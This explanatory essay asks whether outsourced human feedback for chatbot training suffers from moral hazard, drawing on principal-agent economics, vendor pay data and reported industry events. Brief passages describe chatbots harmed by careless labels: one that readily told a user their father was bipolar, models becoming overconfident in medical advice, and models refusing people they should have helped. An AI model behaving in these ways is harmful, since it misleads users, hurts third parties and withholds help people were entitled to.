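# Does outsourcing human feedback lower its quality when annotators bear none of the consequences?

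## How outsourced feedback is produced and who pays for a bad label

Companies that build AI chatbots use human feedback to turn a model that only continues text into one that answers questions and refuses dangerous requests. Annotators are people paid to compare the model's answers, grade them, correct them or write better ones, and the company trains the model on the results. Many annotators never deal with that company, the developer. It buys their judgments from a vendor, a firm that recruits and manages annotators.

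An annotator who approves a bad answer makes the model slightly worse, but has already been paid for the label by the time a user gets bad advice. Economists have studied similar arrangements in other trades, above all in mortgage lending, where lenders sold their loans to investors and, on one well-known account of the 2008 financial crisis, took less care to check whether borrowers could repay. The question is whether feedback also gets worse when the people giving it bear none of the consequences.

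### What vendors sell in 2026

The classic product is the preference label, a record of which of two or more model answers an annotator judged better. Vendors still sell these labels, but they now also sell a lot of longer, more specialized work. For the feature that appeared in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a reporter for The Verge and New York Magazine interviewed more than 30 workers across the supply chain. Some wrote rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer must contain. Others graded the rubrics, graded chatbot answers against them, or wrote the ideal answer, called the "golden output". Vendors also pay for "stumpers", which are requests that current models get wrong, and for whole simulated workplaces. In these, a team of consultants or bankers role-plays a company and produces a hundred or more meeting notes, presentations and forecasts. A second team then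 uses the documents to build tasks that a model working inside the fake company fails.

Developers use these rubrics because most work has no automatic test. They can train a model to code by trial and error because a program can be run to see if it works. No such test exists for a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy, so developers are paying professionals to write rubrics instead.

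Lora Kelley's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026) reports that Mercor, a vendor founded in 2023, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or roughly $130 each. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes Mercor, Surge, Outlier and similar firms as middlemen who find credentialed professionals for developers such as OpenAI and Meta.

Some annotators work for a developer directly, but that doesn't by itself give them a stake in the model. Gretel Kahn interviewed two of them for the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*. Darius Osborne works for Meta, checking AI-generated videos for visual errors and inappropriate content. Khaleda Khan spent six months at xAI, tracing how its chatbot, Grok, arrived at its answers and correcting it when it made up facts about politics or crime. xAI did not renew her contract,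 so whatever Grok did later had no consequences for her.

### How annotators get paid

Most annotators earn by the hour or by the task. In its job advertisement *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, Mercor offers $50 to $60 an hour for writing research questions, answers and evaluation materials, at 10 to 20 hours a week. The worker is an independent contractor, and Mercor can end the project early "depending on needs and performance." Bisma Farooq, a journalist in India whom Kahn also interviewed, was paid by the task at the vendor Invisible Technologies, so she earned more by finishing more tasks.

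Annotators' pay varies widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks advertised pay, and for jobs open to US residents on December 4, 2026, the best-paying platform typically offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. In law, medicine and finance, rates ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop*, which draws mostly on reporting from 2023 and 2024, gives a figure as low as $2 an hour in Kenya, compared with $10 to $25 for the same type of work in the United States. Former employees of Scale AI, another big vendor, said its rates changed with the number of annotators available and how quickly the customer needed the data, neither of which depends on the quality of the labels.

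The developer pays the vendor. According to Digital Divide Data, itself a vendor, an ordinary comparison costs the developer from well under a dollar to several dollars, expert judgments can cost much more, and a production program can need tens of thousands of judgments. Under a flat price per comparison, the developer pays as much for a careless judgment as for a careful one, unless it can identify the careless one and send it back.

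AI models now produce much of the feedback that annotators used to, and they are attractive because they cost less. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a preference label on a pair of summaries cost about 6 cents from a language model and 67 cents from a person. The human figure came from a commercial price list (304 words at 11 cents per 50 words) and left out the cost of training annotators or hiring experts, so the true gap may well have been wider. Developers seldom publish what share of their feedback is human today. Often a person writes the rubric and a model applies it to thousands of answers. This requires fewer human judgments but makes each one matter more, because a carelessly written criterion distorts every score that depends on it.

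### One preference label and one safety label

In an invented but ordinary case, a user asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets. The developer generates two answers and sends the pair to a vendor. Answer A is a confident yes in tidy paragraphs. Answer B is clumsier but better, because it includes a warning that ibuprofen can weaken some of these drugs and strain the kidneys, and a question about which drug the user takes. An annotator who looks the drugs up might need six minutes to see that B is better, while one who judges by tone can pick A in one minute. At a dollar per comparison, the careful annotator earns $10 an hour and the careless one earns $60.

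The label then goes to a reviewer at the vendor, who is usually another annotator working against another clock. Approving it is quicker than redoing the research. The vendor delivers the batch, and the developer uses it to train a reward model, a model that learns from preference labels to score answers and whose scores then guide the training of the main model. In the standard recipe, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and the probability that a person prefers B to A is

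P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A)))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A wrong label therefore pushes A's score up and B's down.

One wrong label among tens of thousands hardly matters, but habitual carelessness does. Suppose careful annotators would choose B 90% of the time, but annotators pick a fifth of the labels at random. The recorded share for B drops to 82% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5), and the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers shrinks from about 2.2 to about 1.5. Training still moves the main model in the right direction, but less strongly. It's worse if annotators all take the same shortcut. If most of them pick whichever answer sounds more confident, the reward model learns to score confidence highly. The main model then becomes more confident even on questions no annotator saw, and eventually gives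 Answer A to a user with bad kidneys.

A safety label is a judgment of whether a prompt or an answer is harmful or breaks a rule. *I Work in Hollywood* describes a screenwriter's similar work, which involved reading conversations between users and a chatbot, grading the chatbot's response from 1 to 5 against a rulebook known as the "bible", and justifying the grade in writing. Users asked whether their feelings were justified, or whether they were lovable. The chatbot at the time would readily tell a user that their father was bipolar.

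Suppose an annotator gives that response a 5 because it sounds warm. The grade reaches the developer the same way the preference label does, but the developer has more uses for it, such as training the reward model, training a filter that blocks bad answers, or deciding whether a new version is safe to release. In that last case, the wrong label hides an existing fault without changing the model's behavior. The person harmed could be the user or the father, who never used the chatbot. Annotators can also mark harmless answers as harmful. The model then refuses people it should have helped, and few of them will know what they missed.

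### Who loses what

The annotator's loss from a bad label is small and capped. If a reviewer catches the error, the vendor can refuse to pay for the item or drop the annotator from the project. Being dropped is serious for someone who lives on this income, and the workers in the feature that 凤凰网 translated dread it. But managers also threatened to drop people for being slow. At most, the annotator loses some pay and future work, since no vendor will try to recover the cost of a bad model from a contractor earning $50 an hour. Economists call this limited liability. Annotators also often don't know whose model they are working on. Privacy International notes that some Kenyans who labeled data for a platform called Remotasks had no idea that Scale AI owned it.

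A vendor has more to lose. It may have to redo a rejected batch at its own expense, and a dissatisfied developer can switch vendors. The vendor's share of this risk depends on the contract. Digital Divide Data lists three common pricing models, each of which divides risk between buyer and vendor differently. Still, the vendor's risk normally ends once the developer has accepted the work.

After that, the developer bears the losses from bad labels. The money it spent on the labels is the smaller part. If it notices the fault before release, it may have to repeat a training run and delay the product. If it notices afterwards, it may lose customers or face a lawsuit. It will rarely be able to recover these losses from those who supplied the labels, because training blends all the labels into a single set of model weights and nobody can easily trace a piece of bad advice to the annotator who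 picked Answer A (the attribution problem).

Users and third parties bear the harm itself. They have no contract with the vendor or the annotator and had no say in how either worked. So the losses grow with distance from the annotator, who alone knows for certain whether anybody looked up the drugs.

### Moral hazard and the comparison with mortgages

Moral hazard means taking less care because the harm from carelessness falls on someone else, who cannot see how much care you took. If the developer could watch the annotator consult a drug reference, it could pay the annotator to do so, and it wouldn't matter much who bore the eventual harm. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) and *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) both apply the term to annotation in this sense. In the second paper, the annotator bears the burden of the effort and the company cannot directly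 observe the quality it is buying.

This care is screening effort, the unobserved work of finding out whether a borrower or a model answer is as good as it looks. Examples include the six minutes spent with the drug reference and a loan officer's phone call to check that an applicant has the job listed on the form.

Such work produces two kinds of information. Hard information is easy to record and check, like a credit score. Soft information takes judgment to gather and is difficult for a buyer to verify, like a loan officer's sense that an applicant's employer is about to fail. In feedback work, whether code runs and how long an annotator spent on a task are hard information, while whether advice is sound for the person who asked is mostly soft. Preference labels look like hard information because the developer receives a record that B beat A, but that record is the same whether the annotator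 did the research or chose at random. A rubric makes some of the judgment easier to check, though writing a good one still takes soft judgment.

Securitization means pooling loans and selling investors the right to the repayments. In older mortgage lending, a bank lent money and collected the repayments for decades, so it bore the loss if a borrower defaulted. Under securitization, the lender sells the loan soon after making it, often to a firm that pools it with thousands of others. The lender can then lend the money again, and the investors take most of the losses from defaults. A mortgage broker, who finds the borrower and helps with the paperwork, may earn a fee when the loan closes and have no stake in it afterwards. The investors never meet the borrowers, so they rely on the hard information in the loan file and have to hope that someone earlier in the chain gathered the soft information.

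The annotator resembles a loan broker, who handles each case directly and earns a fee for completing it. The vendor resembles the lender, which gathers many loans and sells them, and the developer resembles the investor who buys them. But the investor bears the final loss on a loan, whereas a developer uses the feedback it buys to build a product, and some of the loss from bad feedback passes to users and the public.

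Feedback work differs from lending in two more ways. Carelessness is easier to get away with, because a developer with a bad model usually can't identify the bad labels, while an investor at least knows which loan defaulted. But the developer can check a label more easily, because it has everything the annotator saw. It can give the ibuprofen question and both answers to a pharmacist and find out whether the label was right, whereas an investor can't go back to the day of the loan and interview the borrower.

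### What exactly is in question

The claim that outsourcing lowers quality through moral hazard implies that annotators, vendors or both would produce better labels if they bore some of the consequences of a worse model, even with the same task, instructions, time and pay.

A good deal of alarming evidence about label quality doesn't show whether outsourcing to annotators with no stake in the results lowers it. A dataset full of errors might have had just as many if the developer's own staff had made it, because the questions were hard. Errors can also come from a lack of skill rather than a lack of effort. A diligent generalist can miss a drug interaction that a pharmacist would spot, and a financial stake wouldn't give the generalist that knowledge. A stake could help with a pharmacist who knows the answer but can't be bothered to read both responses.

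Outsourcing also tends to change several things at once. One annotator in the feature that 凤凰网 translated, who goes by Katya, enjoyed her first project for Mercor, which involved writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. A later project gave her nearly the same work and the same amount of time, but she also had to stump the model and was paid $8 an hour less. If her work got worse, moral hazard is a poor explanation, because she had no stake in the model on either project, while her workload rose and her hourly pay fell.

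There are three main views. The first is that annotators and vendors take less care when they don't bear the consequences, because care takes effort that is hard to observe and mostly benefits someone else. The second is that developers can still get careful work through checks, selective hiring and the promise of repeat business, without making annotators or vendors share the losses. The third is that bad labels come mainly from ambiguous tasks, poor instructions, rushed schedules and low pay, and would be about as bad even if annotators had a stake in the model.

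## The case that separation weakens care

The view that annotators take less care because they don't bear the consequences rests on four premises:

1. Careful judgment costs the annotator something.
2. The developer can't see how careful the annotator was.
3. The annotator's pay doesn't depend on it.
4. Nothing else makes the annotator careful anyway.

If all four premises hold, a sensible annotator does as little as the vendor will accept. This doesn't require anyone to be dishonest or unusually lazy. None of the four is far-fetched, though the last is much less certain than the others.

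### Hidden effort

The standard account of the problem comes from the economist Bengt Holmström. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) models an employer who can't observe a worker's effort, only the result, which depends partly on effort and partly on luck. The employer can't enforce a contract that requires effort, because they could never prove a breach. They can tie pay to the result instead, but then the worker bears the risk of bad luck and will want compensation for it. The best available contract is a compromise between motivating the worker and limiting that risk, and Holmström proved that under it the employer would still like more effort than the worker supplies.

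One of his examples is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine is likely to run. With the numbers he chose, the repairman's effort is 1 if the owner can watch him. If the owner sees only how long the machine runs, the best contract gets an effort of ½. On a flat fee, the repairman would make no effort at all, since he would rather not exert himself and his pay would be the same either way. An annotator is closer to the repairman on a flat fee, since her pay doesn't depend on how the model turns out.

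Holmström also proved that any signal carrying extra information about effort can improve the contract, however noisy it is, as long as it costs nothing to collect. Even "the most casual supervision" helps, so the developer doesn't need to see everything. But the proof doesn't establish how much a signal is worth, and a very faint one, such as a single preference label, may be worth almost nothing.

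### What care costs an annotator

If a quicker comparison than the ibuprofen question also pays $1, an annotator who reads both answers properly in four minutes earns $15 an hour, while one who skims them in thirty seconds earns $120. In the extra three and a half minutes, the careful annotator could have skimmed seven more comparisons, so they give up $7 in pay for each label they do properly.

Refusing to pay for wrong labels doesn't close this gap. Even if a reviewer caught every error, an annotator who flipped a coin every thirty seconds would be right half the time and earn $60 an hour, while a careful annotator who was right nine times out of ten would earn $13.50. The threat of losing all future work is a stronger deterrent, and people who think buyers can manage the problem rely on it heavily.

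If a vendor pays annotators $50 an hour, careful and careless ones earn the same, so skimming doesn't raise anyone's pay. An annotator can still half-read the answers or leave the task open while doing something else, but she gains a rest rather than an extra $105. However, a vendor paying by the hour wants to know what it got for the hour, and finished comparisons are the easiest thing to count. If it expects 30 an hour, the annotator has two minutes for each, and the vendor will drop her if she takes four.

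*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs like this, in which one part is easy to measure and another isn't. Paying for the easily measured part pulls effort away from the rest. In one of their models, a homeowner hires a building contractor and can measure whether he finishes on time but not his attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality, because any bonus would make the contractor focus only on finishing on time. Holmström and Milgrom suggest that similar reasoning may explain why a publication pays a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a salary.

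By this logic, paying per comparison is about the worst way to get careful judgment. Hiring independent contractors for it is also odd. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), discusses research on how electronics firms organized their sales. Firms were more likely to use their own employees, on fixed wages, when a salesperson's performance was harder to evaluate. The independent agents worked entirely on commission. Vendors, however, often buy work that is hard to evaluate from independent contractors.

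Careful checking may also become more expensive as models improve. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) deals with people who check an AI's output and choose how much effort to put in. It builds on Bastani and Cachon (2025), who found that under some payment schemes, the cost of keeping checkers attentive can grow rapidly as the AI becomes more accurate. Suppose a developer pays only for errors found, and a careful check takes $1 worth of the annotator's time and never misses an error. To cover that time, the developer must pay $5 per error if one answer in five contains an error, but $100 if only one in a hundred does.

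### Careful judgments and coin flips

Shang Liu, Hanzhao Wang, Zhongyao Ma and Xiaocheng Li apply Holmström's framework to annotators in *How Humans Help LLMs*. Their annotator has a commitment level, written η (the Greek letter eta), which lies between 0 and 1. On each comparison, she judges carefully with probability η, and her choice then reflects a real preference. Otherwise she flips a coin. If a careful annotator would choose B with probability p, she chooses B with probability

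P(B) = ηp + (1 − η)/2

An annotator with η = 1 is careful every time, and one with η = 0 guesses every time. The annotators in the ibuprofen example who picked a fifth of their labels at random had η = 0.8. Carelessness is hard to detect on close calls. If careful annotators would choose B 55% of the time, an annotator with η = 0.5 would choose it 52.5% of the time, so it can take many labels to tell them apart.

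Here η is the hidden action. The annotator's welfare is

G(w) − E(η)

where G(w) is the value to her of her pay, w, and E(η) is the cost of her effort. Liu and colleagues assume that effort costs more as η rises, and that each further improvement is at least as hard as the one before. If w is the same whatever η is, the annotator can't do anything about the first term. She can only make the second as small as possible, which means choosing η = 0. This is the whole moral hazard argument in one line.

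The developer doesn't necessarily want η = 1 either. The authors assume that extra care becomes less valuable to the developer as the labels improve, so beyond some point it isn't worth the price. The complaint is that annotators take much less care than the developer would willingly pay for if it could observe how careful they were.

Liu and colleagues list exhaustion and lack of expertise among the common causes of bad labels, and they don't accuse annotators of bad intentions. But their model also includes the strong premise that, without monitoring, "human nature will cause them to provide random effort-saving annotations."

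### Why the trained model doesn't expose a careless annotator

Liu and colleagues think it is nearly impossible to assess an individual annotator by training the model and seeing how good it is, which makes it hard for the developer to pay annotators for results. People legitimately prefer different answers, so the developer can't be certain that any particular label is a mistake. Nobody knows exactly how the quality of the labels affects the finished model, which developers evaluate on dozens of measures. Developers also pool each annotator's labels with other people's, and often with data from AI models, so it is hard to trace a result to one annotator.

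Suppose a thousand annotators supply a thousand labels each, all with a commitment level of η = 0.9, and one of them starts guessing every time. The average commitment level falls from 0.9 to 0.8991. The developer could retrain the model without her labels and compare the two versions, but random differences between training runs would almost certainly hide the effect. It would also have to repeat the test for each of the other 999 annotators. The developer would soon notice if all of them started guessing, but if a third did, it might notice a problem without knowing which annotators were responsible.

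### Why a share of the gains hardly helps

A developer that can't identify the careless annotators could still give all of them a share of whatever the model gains. Holmström (1982) analyzed this arrangement, which encourages free riding, in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. Suppose two annotators split the value of their work equally, and an hour of care by either one adds $50 but takes effort she values at $30. If both are careful, each comes out $20 ahead. But each gets only $25 from her own care, less than the $30 of effort it takes, so she does better by slacking, whatever the other does.

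Holmström proved that no rule for dividing exactly what a team produces can get efficient effort from every member. Border goes through the proof in *Moral hazard in teams* (2004). Efficiency requires each member to keep working until the burden of a bit more effort equals the value it adds. She will do that only if she receives the full value of what she adds, so her pay has to rise by a dollar whenever the team's output does. With two members, the team would have to pay out two more dollars for every extra dollar it produced.

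That reasoning only covers rules under which pay changes smoothly with output, so Border gives a fuller proof that covers the other rules too. Because nobody knows who slacked, any drop in output has to cut every member's pay by enough to deter her from causing it. But the members' combined pay falls only by the amount of the lost output, which isn't enough to deter all of them.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* applies the same theory to teams of AI agents. As *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) formulates it, a member with a share α of the team's return weighs the cost of effort against

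α × ∂Y/∂e

where ∂Y/∂e is the amount that a little more of her effort adds to the team's output. An annotator who supplies 1,000 of a million labels, and shares any gain equally per label, has an α of 0.1%.

Suppose careful labeling would make the model $10 million more valuable, each label contributes equally, and the developer splits the entire gain equally among its 1,000 annotators. If everyone is careful, each annotator receives $10,000. If one annotator guesses while the rest are careful, the total gain shrinks by $10,000, but her share shrinks by only $10. Being careful would have taken her an extra three and a half minutes on each of 1,000 comparisons, or about 58 hours, so her stake in the model pays her about 17 cents an hour for taking care.

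So the moral hazard argument undermines the most obvious remedy for moral hazard. It also makes outsourced and in-house work look less different. A developer's employee might hold some of its stock, but she also gains almost nothing from one more careful label. If employees are more careful than contractors, the reason is probably something else, such as a manager who reads their work.

A stake could matter much more to a vendor than to an individual annotator. If one vendor supplies 300,000 of the million labels, its share is 30%, and it receives 30 cents of each extra dollar that better quality brings in. The vendor would then have a good reason to try to identify careless annotators, though it would still need a way to do so.

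Border describes a team pay scheme in which everyone gets a bonus if output reaches a target and nobody gets anything if it falls short, so a member who slacks loses her whole bonus. But with a million labels, nobody could set the target precisely enough for one careless annotator to make the difference. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) considers a "massacre" contract, which punishes all members but one when the result is poor. This can produce efficient effort from risk-averse members, but only if the punishment is severe enough to deter them from slacking, and limited liability rules that out for annotators.

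### Effort and honesty

An annotator can work hard and still submit a label she doesn't believe. She might spend six minutes on the ibuprofen question, conclude that B is better, and mark A because she expects the reviewer to prefer it and doesn't want a disagreement on her record. The commitment level doesn't capture this, because Liu and colleagues assume that an annotator who has judged carefully reports her real preference.

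Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (2025), treat effort and truthfulness as separate parts of an annotator's strategy. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013) had already proposed a payment scheme under which working as hard as possible and then reporting honestly is an equilibrium, meaning that no annotator gains by being the only one to do otherwise. But that scheme was for questions with a true answer, such as whether something is good or bad. Manyika and colleagues model pairwise comparisons, using the same assumptions that developers make when they train reward models.

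They define three conditions for a good payment scheme, one of which concerns effort, and propose a scheme, Acyclic Peer Agreement, that they "hope to prove" can meet all three. So far, they have clarified the problem more than solved it. Their work also makes the developer's position look worse, because there are now two things the developer can't see. Paying for more effort could even waste money if annotators use the effort to work out what the reviewer wants.

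### Habits, pride and interest

Coin flips simplify the mathematics, but a careless annotator in a hurry is more likely to follow a habit, such as always choosing the longer answer. Suppose the shorter answer is better, careful annotators choose it 90% of the time, and everyone has η = 0.5, so they are careful half the time. If they flip coins the other half, the shorter answer still gets 70% of the labels. If they choose the longer answer instead, the shorter one gets only 45%, and the reward model learns that the worse answer is better. Buying more labels helps with coin flips because the errors cancel out, but when annotators share a habit, it only makes the wrong result more certain. An annotator following a habit also gives the same answer each time, so a developer won't catch her by repeating a comparison.

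Liu and colleagues also assume that η is the same for every item. A real annotator would save the most effort by guessing on the items that take longest. She might be careful on 80% of her comparisons and contribute nothing on the long medical and legal ones, where the developer most needs her judgment. The moral hazard argument still holds under both of these departures from the model, and the damage is worse than the coin-flip formula implies.

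A bigger problem for this argument is its assumption that careful annotators report a real preference. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues cite sixty years of behavioral research in which people answered questions without having an opinion, or formed one on the spot from cues in the context. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on preference labels.) They argue that this is common in the value judgments that matter most for AI alignment. If they are right, even a careful annotator may have no settled preference to report, and giving her a stake in the model wouldn't create one.

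The weakest premise is that only money makes people careful. Holmström and Milgrom themselves assume that a worker may enjoy working up to some limit and needs incentives only to go further. In his Nobel lecture, Holmström likewise describes effort as costly "beyond some base level." In the annotator model, someone on flat pay then chooses her base level of η instead of 0. That level might be 0.9 for a pharmacist who finds the questions interesting, and 0.3 for the same pharmacist on her four-hundredth comparison of the week. If it is as high as the developer would want, there is no moral hazard problem. Theory can't determine how high it is, which is why experiments on people's motives matter so much here.

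Separation can weaken these other motives too. Holmström notes in the lecture that people want appreciation for their work, and he expects the hope of impressing someone to be a stronger motive inside firms than in markets, because employees usually know whom they should impress. An annotator who doesn't know whose model she is training doesn't know whom to impress. She may still take pride in her work, but how much that pride costs her depends on how the vendor pays. She loses nothing by reading both answers properly if she earns an hourly wage with no quota, but at $1 a comparison she gives up $105 for every hour she spends reading them properly.

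## The case that buyers can secure quality without shifting losses

Some people think developers can get good labels from annotators who don't share the losses from bad ones, much as a chef gets good fish by smelling it, sending back a bad box and changing suppliers if it happens again. They can accept that flat pay rewards skimming. They argue that bad labels cost the developer money, so it has a reason to look for carelessness, and it has the power to act when it finds some.

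### Checking the work and sending it back

The attribution problem matters most if the developer has to train a model to find out whether the labels are good. Often the developer can check them by having someone redo a few.

Suppose a vendor delivers 5,000 medical comparisons at $1 each. The developer has pharmacists redo 100 of them and accepts the batch if the annotators agreed with the pharmacists on at least 80. If careful annotators agree with a pharmacist 90% of the time, their batch will almost always pass. Annotators who guess on half the comparisons will agree only about 70% of the time, and their batch will pass about one time in 60.

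A vendor can lose money on a rejected batch. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂*. A vendor with the same costs would spend about $3,300 on annotators for this batch, and as much again if it had to redo everything at its own expense. Redoing it would turn a gross profit of about $1,700 into a loss of about $1,700, which gives the vendor a reason to avoid rejection even without a share in the model.

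The developer's own employees do some of this checking. OpenAI's job advertisement *Program Manager, Human Data* lists duties that include writing instructions, calibrating annotators and assessing their labels. The job pays $207,000 to $230,000 plus equity, so the person checking the labels, unlike the annotators, owns a small share of the company.

Training can also expose a bad vendor more easily than a bad annotator. Huang Xiaoyi and Wang Zhaoyang (2026), in *AI 数据公司凶猛*, describe Chinese developers running ablations, in which they train a model with and without a set of data and compare the results. Some found that the data was a mess and blacklisted the vendor. A researcher told Huang and Wang that one team had divided its model's work into more than twenty basic abilities and eighty or ninety fields of use. The team adds data for particular abilities or fields and runs experiments to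 see which improve. Such experiments might expose a vendor that supplied all the data for a field, though they would still miss one careless annotator among a thousand.

### Why removal is a stake

An annotator who could lose future work over a careless label has something at stake, though she would lose the same amount whether the model failed or earned billions. Her loss depends on whether somebody catches her, which is tied much more closely to her own work than the model's success is. Removal also avoids part of the limited liability problem, because it takes away future pay.

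Suppose a project is worth $30 an hour more to an annotator than her best alternative, after allowing for the effort of being careful. She works 20 hours a week and expects ten more weeks, so removal would cost her $6,000. If a week of skimming adds five percentage points to her chance of removal, it costs her $300 on average, or $15 for each hour she works. By comparison, an equal share in a $10 million improvement to the model came to about 17 cents for an hour of care.

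An annotator's fear of losing the job depends on how much better it is than her next-best option, and a high rate doesn't guarantee a big gap. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October 2026. An attorney with no other work has a lot to lose at that rate, but one who is turning away clients at the same rate has nothing to lose. When an employer deliberately pays more than people could get elsewhere, partly so that they'll fear losing the job, economists call the pay an efficiency wage. A vendor that cuts its rates to the minimum people will accept saves money but gives up most of this deterrent.

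Vendors remove people for taking shortcuts. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) describes contractors who reviewed ChatGPT prompts and reportedly lost the work because they had used AI tools for it. The agencies involved manage more than 10,000 contractors and audit them for AI use. But an annotator who reads half of each response and picks one herself tends to leave fewer traces than one who pastes in a chatbot's answer.

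Buyers might also catch careless annotators by monitoring them more closely. Katya, the Mercor annotator in the feature that 凤凰网 translated, had to agree to monitoring software on her computer before she could start work. Plaintiffs in a class action covered by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre allege that Mercor monitors contractors' computers and shares the data with clients. Mercor disputes the lawsuits' claims.

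### The next contract

A vendor with a good reputation has more to lose than any annotator. Innodata (2025), a publicly traded vendor, told investors that a contract worth up to $8 million in 2023 had grown into business worth about $135 million a year by February 2025. It said the work had let it show its quality. Companies tend to explain their growth this way, and developers were buying more data from every vendor at the time. Still, saving $4 million by skimping on the first contract would have been a bad trade if it had jeopardized the later business.

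Vendors also depend on a few customers. 茄子 notes that developers of AI models supplied about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026. And a vendor can't keep selling a developer the same material. Huang and Wang explain that once it has covered one branch of law, it has to move on to another, so the developer regularly gets a chance to leave. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant buyers of American mortgages, could similarly threaten to stop buying from a lender.

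Buyers can leave a vendor fairly easily. In The Information's *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, Stephanie Palazzolo writes that contracts can be as small as a few hundred thousand dollars, that some developers, such as Anthropic, have tried many vendors, and that no vendor seems to have a lasting advantage over the others.

The same conditions make it easier for a bad vendor to find its next customer. Palazzolo also found that individual researchers often make their own deals with vendors. A researcher who gets a bad batch may never mention it to another team that is about to sign with the same vendor. OpenAI manages its vendors through a central data team, so it should find it easier to keep track of which ones did poor work.

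### Who switched vendors, and why

The most famous customer departures, those from Scale AI, had little to do with quality. In June 2025 Meta took a 49% stake in Scale and hired its founder. Google, then Scale's largest customer, had planned to spend about $200 million with it that year. Storyboard18, citing Reuters, reported that Google planned to leave amid concern that a competitor would learn about the research of Scale's customers. Chawla (2025), in *Meta’s $14.3 Billion Stake in Scale AI Sparks Client Exodus*, reports that xAI was also trying to leave and that Microsoft was taking a similar approach. NewsX reported that the head of Handshake, a rival vendor, said its demand had "tripled overnight".

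These departures are good evidence that developers can take a lot of money elsewhere at short notice, but not that they do so because of careless labels. If anything, they weaken the case for relying on repeat business, because a vendor has less reason to spend money on satisfying its largest customer if it might lose that customer however good its labels are.

OpenAI's break with Scale is closer to a decision about quality. A spokesperson told Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, that OpenAI had concluded over the previous six to twelve months that it needed more expertise than Scale could provide. There is some reason to doubt this explanation, because OpenAI confirmed the break only days after the Meta deal. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI*, reported that its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had just said it would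 keep working with Scale and had stressed the value of diverse vendors. But Forbes had already reported that OpenAI had been winding down the work for months. Even on OpenAI's account, Scale's problem was a lack of expertise, so a vendor with diligent generalists would have lost the business too.

In *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, Casilli relays a TechCrunch report that Meta found Scale's data below the promised standard and turned to Mercor and Surge. This account deserves some caution because it is secondhand and Casilli is a fierce critic who likens the Scale deal to a Ponzi scheme. If the account is right, it supports those who favor switching suppliers over shared ownership, since Meta owned nearly half of Scale and still went to its competitors for good labels.

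Meta later suspended its work with Mercor too, this time because of a security breach that may have exposed developers' training methods, as The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported. It hadn't resumed the work by late July 2026. Of the changes that made headlines, most were about secrets, one was about expertise and one was reportedly about bad data. The blacklisting that Huang and Wang describe is the clearest example of developers punishing vendors for poor work.

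### Bringing the work in-house

A developer that doesn't trust any vendor can hire annotators itself, then watch them work, ask why they preferred an answer, and keep the good ones. xAI had an in-house team of 1,500. In September 2025 it tested them in areas such as coding, finance and medicine, and the next night it laid off at least 500, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. xAI said it wanted more specialists. The company, now SpaceXAI, still trains its own annotators, judging by its job advertisement *Onboarding & Training Specialist*.

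Among Chinese developers, the maker of Kimi seldom buys data from outside, according to Huang and Wang, while ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba bought more of it in 2026. ByteDance also merged several of its purchasing and quality-checking teams into one department. At some Chinese developers, researchers label data themselves while they wait for access to chips. They at least know what the labels are for and will hear about it if the model gets worse.

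But no developer can easily employ specialists in every branch of law, medicine and finance. Anthropic's *Program Operations Manager* describes a compromise in which the company's own staff work with outside experts, including clinical pharmacists and securities lawyers. The manager also oversees data integrity across a vendor partner. This gives Anthropic some of an employer's control without requiring it to hire every expert full-time.

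### When the threat of removal fails

Removal deters carelessness only if the annotator has future work to lose. If the annotator in the earlier example has one week left instead of ten, removal costs her $600. The same five-point risk then costs her $1.50 an hour instead of $15, and she may well skim. The result is the same if the project has months to run but she could find an equally good one within a week.

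Katya's first Mercor project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor canceled it a few days later. She had been counting on the money to rent an apartment. However carefully she worked, she didn't get a third day. A few days after the cancellation, Mercor sent her another offer, with an induction call on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She hadn't done anything wrong, so her case doesn't prove that careless annotators get new work as quickly. But a vendor that recruits this fast leaves itself little time to check anyone's record.

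The threat can even backfire if managers also drop people for being slow.

Some faults turn up long after the annotators have gone. SWE-bench Verified tests models' coding ability on tasks that people had screened. Huang and Wang report that OpenAI eventually stopped using it after an audit of 138 tasks found serious problems in 59.4% of them. By the time a developer discovers such faults, it has usually paid for the work, and without a warranty it may have no claim on anyone.

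Sometimes the vendor also goes out of business. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Sama, which used to work for both companies, is liquidating and blames lawsuits. Buyers can't punish a company in liquidation by withholding its next contract. Losing future work is also little threat to a vendor that expects to close, just as it is to an annotator in her last week.

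### Harm that costs the developer nothing

 

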